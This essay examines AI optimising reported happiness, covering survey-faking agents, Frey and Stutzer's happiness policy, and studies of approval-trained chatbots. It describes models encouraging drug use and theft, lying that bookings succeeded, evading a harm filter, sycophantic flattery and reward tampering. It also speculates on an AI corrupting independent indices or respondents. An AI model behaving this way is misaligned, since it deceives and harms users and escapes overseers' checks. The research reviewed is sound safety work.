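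The last agent in the table is the most relevant to a strong optimiser. Its designer could test it on the survey and improve it repeatedly, and the final version was never caught. Zhang and colleagues find this only mildly worrying, because the agent took 22.5 minutes where a person took about 8, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. That would deter someone taking the survey for the money, but not a government that wanted a higher index score and could buy 10,000 undetected responses for about $62,000. It would be even less of a deterrent to an AI with no other use for its money.

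*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that existing text detectors did little better than guessing against AI agents that imitated a whole person. The agents still left traces in how they behaved across the survey, and a method that combined several of these traces scored 0.14 higher on average than the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, targeted instructions can remove individual traces. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with only 17% of AI agents. These checks rely on current agents' weaknesses and on keeping the tests secret, and a much more capable AI might lack those weaknesses and discover the tests.

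Statisticians can also avoid the problem by choosing respondents themselves. Westwood thinks surveys that draw their samples from lists of addresses are probably immune to invented respondents.

### The case for making happiness the goal

The British economist Richard Layard knew that governments have other motives but still wanted them to aim at happiness. Frey and Gallus quote his 2005 statement that "Happiness should become the goal of policy". Frey and Stutzer quote his argument that principles such as freedom and kindness give little guidance on how to treat criminals or solve traffic problems. He thought officials needed an overall aim for such choices and proposed human happiness. In later work with Frijters, Clark and Krekel, which Stutzer discusses, Layard suggests judging a new tax or regulation by the sum of its effects on everyone's happiness.

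Frey and Stutzer grant that happiness data have advantages over national income. Income figures leave out friendship and independence, and value public services at what they cost instead of what they achieve. Market prices also reflect the wishes of the rich more than those of the poor, while a happiness survey can count everyone equally.

The data can be useful even if nobody's job depends on the national mean. Suppose one programme costs £2 million and raises the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.2 points each, while another costs £3 million and raises that of 2,000 people by 0.5 points each. The first costs £1,000 per point and the second £3,000. Stutzer accepts comparisons like this as a practical tool. Whoever runs the programmes could still coach participants on their answers, but a prime minister would have less reason to interfere than if the national mean decided the election.

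Frey and Stutzer object to going further and maximising the total. One reason is that people get used to many misfortunes. They cite a study in which life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability but almost fully recovered within two years. If Ana became disabled and her answers dropped by one point for two years, a planner adding them up over 40 years would count her disability as a loss of 2 points out of 240. The planner might then decide that disabilities are hardly worth preventing, or that people who adapt easily should pay higher taxes, and surveys can't settle whether that is fair.

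Another objection is that maximisation reduces citizens to "metric stations", who supply readings and have no say in what the government does with them. Stutzer supports this with an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, which were randomly assigned to have either representatives or all the villagers choose a local development project. The two methods produced similar projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice. This is good evidence that people value having a say, but the benefit showed up in what people reported, which weakens it as an objection to Layard. A happiness-maximising government could hold more votes, though an AI might find it easier to produce the feeling of having a say than to give people one.

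Frey and Stutzer propose using happiness research to inform citizens. Researchers would publish what they learn about topics such as unemployment or smoking bans, and parties and voters would argue over what to do. Frey and Stutzer still want national and local happiness figures, as one kind of information among several. Stutzer hopes that people will keep answering honestly if the survey has only this modest role.

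### What would restrain a strong optimiser

In Frey and Stutzer's simple model, a government chooses policies to maximise

G(H, P, I), provided that V ≥ V′

H is the happiness of the population, P the private benefits of holding power and I the governing party's ideological aims. V is the number of votes the government expects, and V′ is the number it needs to stay in office. The government pursues its own mixture of aims if it has votes to spare, and otherwise pursues votes.

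The survey AI fits the same pattern, with S in place of G and the risk of being switched off in place of the election. But even politicians with safe majorities want to be admired and to avoid prison, so the mild historical cheating is a poor guide to how far an AI with a single aim would go.

Elections restrain governments partly because the opposition gains by exposing a false happiness index and can then replace the government. Frey and Gallus regard this competition as essential if happiness research is to benefit citizens. It works only because a defeated government leaves office, so it would restrain an AI only if people could still shut the AI down after exposing a false index.

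Frey and Gallus also suggest having an independent body run the index, much as some countries have independent central banks. Frey doubts this would work even with human governments, because he thinks few central banks are independent in practice and academics may keep quiet about manipulation to protect their funding and chances of an official post. An independent office still makes it harder for a minister to order a false number, because several officials would have to cooperate and any of them might talk. An AI that can break into the office's computers would not need their cooperation. Paper forms and interviewers would delay it for longer than legal independence would.

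Frey's preferred safeguard is for many organisations, such as trade unions and environmental groups, to publish their own indices. A government would have to manipulate each index separately, and if it missed any, the discrepancies would expose it. A moderately capable AI would face the same difficulty. A stronger one could tamper with all the databases at once, or manipulate the people who answer the surveys. If it had frightened Ana or altered her brain, she would give the same 10 to every organisation that asked, and there would be no discrepancies between the indices to expose the AI.

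The alternative that Frey and Stutzer recommend for governments removes the reason to cheat, so it doesn't depend on catching anyone. Applied to an AI, it would mean asking the system to predict how a policy would affect people's answers and letting voters decide. The AI would then no longer be maximising reported happiness, so its designers would have to give it another objective. If they scored it on the accuracy of its predictions, which seems the natural choice, a strong optimiser could predict that Ana will answer 6 next year and then make sure she does.

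## What language models trained on user approval do

The approval signal is the only one of the three versions of reported happiness that researchers can study in working AI systems. These systems aren't strong optimisers, but researchers can observe which ways of raising ratings they learn first.

The most detailed experiment is an early one on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and had already been through safety training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if a company trained it further on ratings from its own users instead of paid raters. Companies have good reasons to try this, since users' ratings are free and satisfied users tend to come back.

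### Ten thumbs up and ten thumbs down

A second language model played the users in place of real people, and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. A training method called KTO then made replies like the top ten's more likely and replies like the bottom ten's less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

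The experiment had four settings with 28 variants between them, and about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | Variants | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 12 | Support for a bad habit they wanted to indulge | Encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Advice on trying something risky | 8 | The conversation after a risky choice that had felt good | Leave out the dangers |
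| Booking tickets and tables | 4 | Hearing that the booking had worked | Claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model told one couple that it had reserved a rooftop table for their anniversary, which would have satisfied them until they arrived at the restaurant. In other conversations it talked users out of booking, or kept asking for details as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

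The therapy replies were worse. A chef who had once overdosed on heroin said a food critic was coming that evening and asked about taking a small amount to get through the visit. The model called this a great idea. It also encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to sell medicine from her workplace, and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

Such replies appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method can only strengthen replies that the model produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces replies like these. They found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The result therefore isn't specific to Llama, though all four models are small by current standards.

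### Finding two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem don't want to be encouraged to take more, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sensible advice. The model also received notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

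When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In an online post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers add that the model harmed gameable users almost as much when they were rare as when they were common. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data, just as a language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about the city.

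In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the clues for identifying them varied. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to rely on the colour. In another, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. In this test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

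Those errors make sense if a wrong guess costs ratings. Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while any other user rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, encouragement earns the higher rating on average when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 5p + 8(1 − p)

which means when p is above 0.6. If half of all users are gameable, a clue only has to be more than 1.5 times as common among them as among the others to push p past 0.6. If 2% are gameable, the clue has to be about 74 times as common.

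The notes in the 2% experiment easily met that standard, because the experimenters had written "gullible" traits only for gameable users. A real company's information about its users is messier, so the result may not carry over to users the company knows little about. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in the conference version of their paper than they were in 2024. They write that the model "can learn" to target such users, and that this depends partly on how easy they are to identify. But people reveal a lot about themselves in long conversations, and some chatbots keep notes on them from one conversation to the next.

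### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety examples into each round of training on ratings did little to reduce the harmful replies, even in runs where those examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told a user interested in a film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter let this through, although the experimenters had told it that hiding errors from the user counted as deception. The agents that Uesato and colleagues trained against a tampering detector had evaded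 it in a similar way.

The filter failed differently in the therapy setting, where it removed most of the harmful replies. The model learned to produce them anyway, and by the end of training the filter was discarding nearly every conversation. The researchers' online post attributes this to the model extrapolating from milder cases. Suppose a stern reply to a heavy drinker scores 5, a slightly indulgent one scores 6, and the filter classes both as harmless. Training makes indulgent replies more likely, and the next round starts from this more indulgent model. Over repeated rounds, the model can learn to give harmful replies even if the filter removes every harmful example.

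If this explanation is right, deleting the fraudulent reports would not make the rest safe to train on. A model can learn the wrong behaviour from the remaining ratings taken together, even though they are all genuine and each reply that earned them is acceptable.

Ordinary safety tests didn't expose the problem either. In the conference version of Williams and colleagues' paper, the original model scored 0.14 on a test of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13. A therapy model trained with the extra safety data scored 0.06, so it appeared less sycophantic than the original even though it still encouraged harmful habits. The test questions didn't include notes about a gullible user, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. A reader of the online post suggested adding such notes. One of the researchers expected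 this to produce much worse scores, but a company would first have to know which notes to add.

### How the models explained themselves

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasons before replying, and to keep asking why until it reached its deepest motive. The model almost always cited the user's well-being. In one test, the researchers told the model that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The model wrote that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug.

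The same model said, when asked, that recommending drug use is never excusable. But when the researchers asked trained models to justify particular harmful replies, the models tended to explain why the replies weren't harmful. This may help explain why ChatGPT encouraged people with psychosis while also stating that nobody should. Training on approval can apparently distort a model's judgement of individual cases but leave its general principle intact, so neither ignorance of the harm nor indifference to it describes the model very well.

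As Turner would expect, the explanations also rarely mentioned ratings, although ratings had produced the behaviour. In one of the exceptions, the model wrote that it had to validate a user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". As in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the written reasoning doesn't establish what the model was aiming at.

### Whether real users would rate this way

The main objection to the experiment is that its users were simulated. In three of the four settings, the user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the researchers were training as the chatbot. Some of what the chatbot learned may therefore have been ways of pleasing Llama rather than people. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, made most of the judgements about harm.

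The settings were also unusually favourable to bad behaviour. Unlike in real life, the booking software failed every time, and people who skipped their medication reliably enjoyed it. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so people who took the chatbot's advice couldn't come back later and complain.

Williams and colleagues concede most of this, but reply that the behaviour requires only a small minority of users who reward it, and that such a minority plausibly exists. Their reply is persuasive for the therapy setting, since some people want permission to relapse, and for the booking setting, since anyone can be fooled about something they can't see. It is weaker for the risky-advice setting, where the reward depended on an artificial rule about how the user's choice turned out.

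They didn't test the model on real users because that would have been costly and, since the conversations involved drugs and violence, ethically difficult. Instead they point to a lower-stakes study with human evaluators, by Wen and colleagues from the same year. It found that training on human feedback led models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions.

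They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on users' feedback. The training may have contributed to the harm, but no one has shown that it did, and people who are already vulnerable may be more likely to use those platforms.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A year before the newer studies, OpenAI had accidentally done something similar with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

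In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.95. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply earns more, 0.84 to 0.75. If they make up 40%, the same scores put the flattering reply ahead, 0.80 to 0.78.

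Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour found no cause for concern, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the problem, because one of its measures was thumbs up and thumbs down, and a model trained to earn approval will do well in a test of approval. The government in the happiness-index example would face the same difficulty if it checked its survey by running the survey again. People who weren't scoring the model by whether they had enjoyed talking to it did notice the problem.

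This case involves real users of a widely used product, so the objections to simulated users don't apply. It is less useful for establishing a cause, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI gives no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible correction for a chatbot whose flattery users tire of after a week, but it could make matters worse with a strong optimiser, because an AI scored on how satisfied Ana will be next year can raise its score by changing what satisfies her.

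### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how people use Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could usually see only the conversation, not what happened afterwards.

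The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

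In typical severe cases, Claude confirmed someone's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or wrote every message in a courtship, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before replying. Users usually asked for this. When Claude agreed with a belief, the user built on that agreement and the belief became more elaborate. Claude made up claims much less often than it agreed with the user's.

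The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held in every subject area.

They also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but above average when people had come to believe something false and acted on it. Most of the people the researchers found in this second group in the December sample still held the false belief.

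So users gave low ratings to the mistakes they noticed and high ratings to some they missed. If Ana's chatbot wrongly persuades her that her sister is plotting against her, Ana may be grateful for the warning and give it a thumbs up. A company that trained on that rating would strengthen the behaviour that misled her.

Sharma and colleagues discuss the comparison's limits. They don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone looking for agreement may rate any friendly answer highly, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The classifications are also rough. More than 95% of the model's judgements were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels.

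They then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer and that companies use as a source of reward. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing replies this way barely changed the share that were disempowering. Adding other aims to the reward seems to have cancelled most of the effect of rewarding approval alone, but not to have discouraged disempowering replies.

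### Threats, forged ratings and missing users

These findings are good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to influence the people who rate it. The simulated experiments show the cause most clearly, and the records from ChatGPT and Claude make it unlikely that the effect is only an artefact of simulation. The evidence for more drastic ways of raising a score is much weaker.

None of these studies reports a model threatening users to get a better rating. That isn't very reassuring, because a chatbot has little to threaten anyone with, a threatened user can give a thumbs down and close the window, and flattery is easier and works better.

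The models also had no access to the stored ratings, so they couldn't edit them. In the 2024 *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment described earlier, Denison and colleagues gave a model the chance to rewrite its own reward, and it did so in only a tiny fraction of trials. Williams and colleagues stress that even this took a carefully designed series of training tasks. The later experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Africa and Ting found stronger effects, but those researchers had also created the opportunity, by teaching the tricks or by letting the model grade itself.

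No one has shown a chatbot replacing its raters or getting rid of the dissatisfied ones. But something like selection happens without any plan, because only people who choose to rate a conversation affect the score. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowering conversations became more common among rated ones during 2025. They suggest several possible reasons, one of which is that better models have fewer simple failures for people to complain about, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. The booking model came closer to selection when it talked people out of booking, since someone who has given up on a trip never finds out that the reservation failed.

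Changing people so that they approve more readily is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. Some of Claude's users seem to have made lasting changes to their beliefs and approved of the result, but nothing in the study suggests that Claude misled them to get better ratings later.

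A model would have a reason to do that only if it were trained over longer periods. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten exchanges and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.
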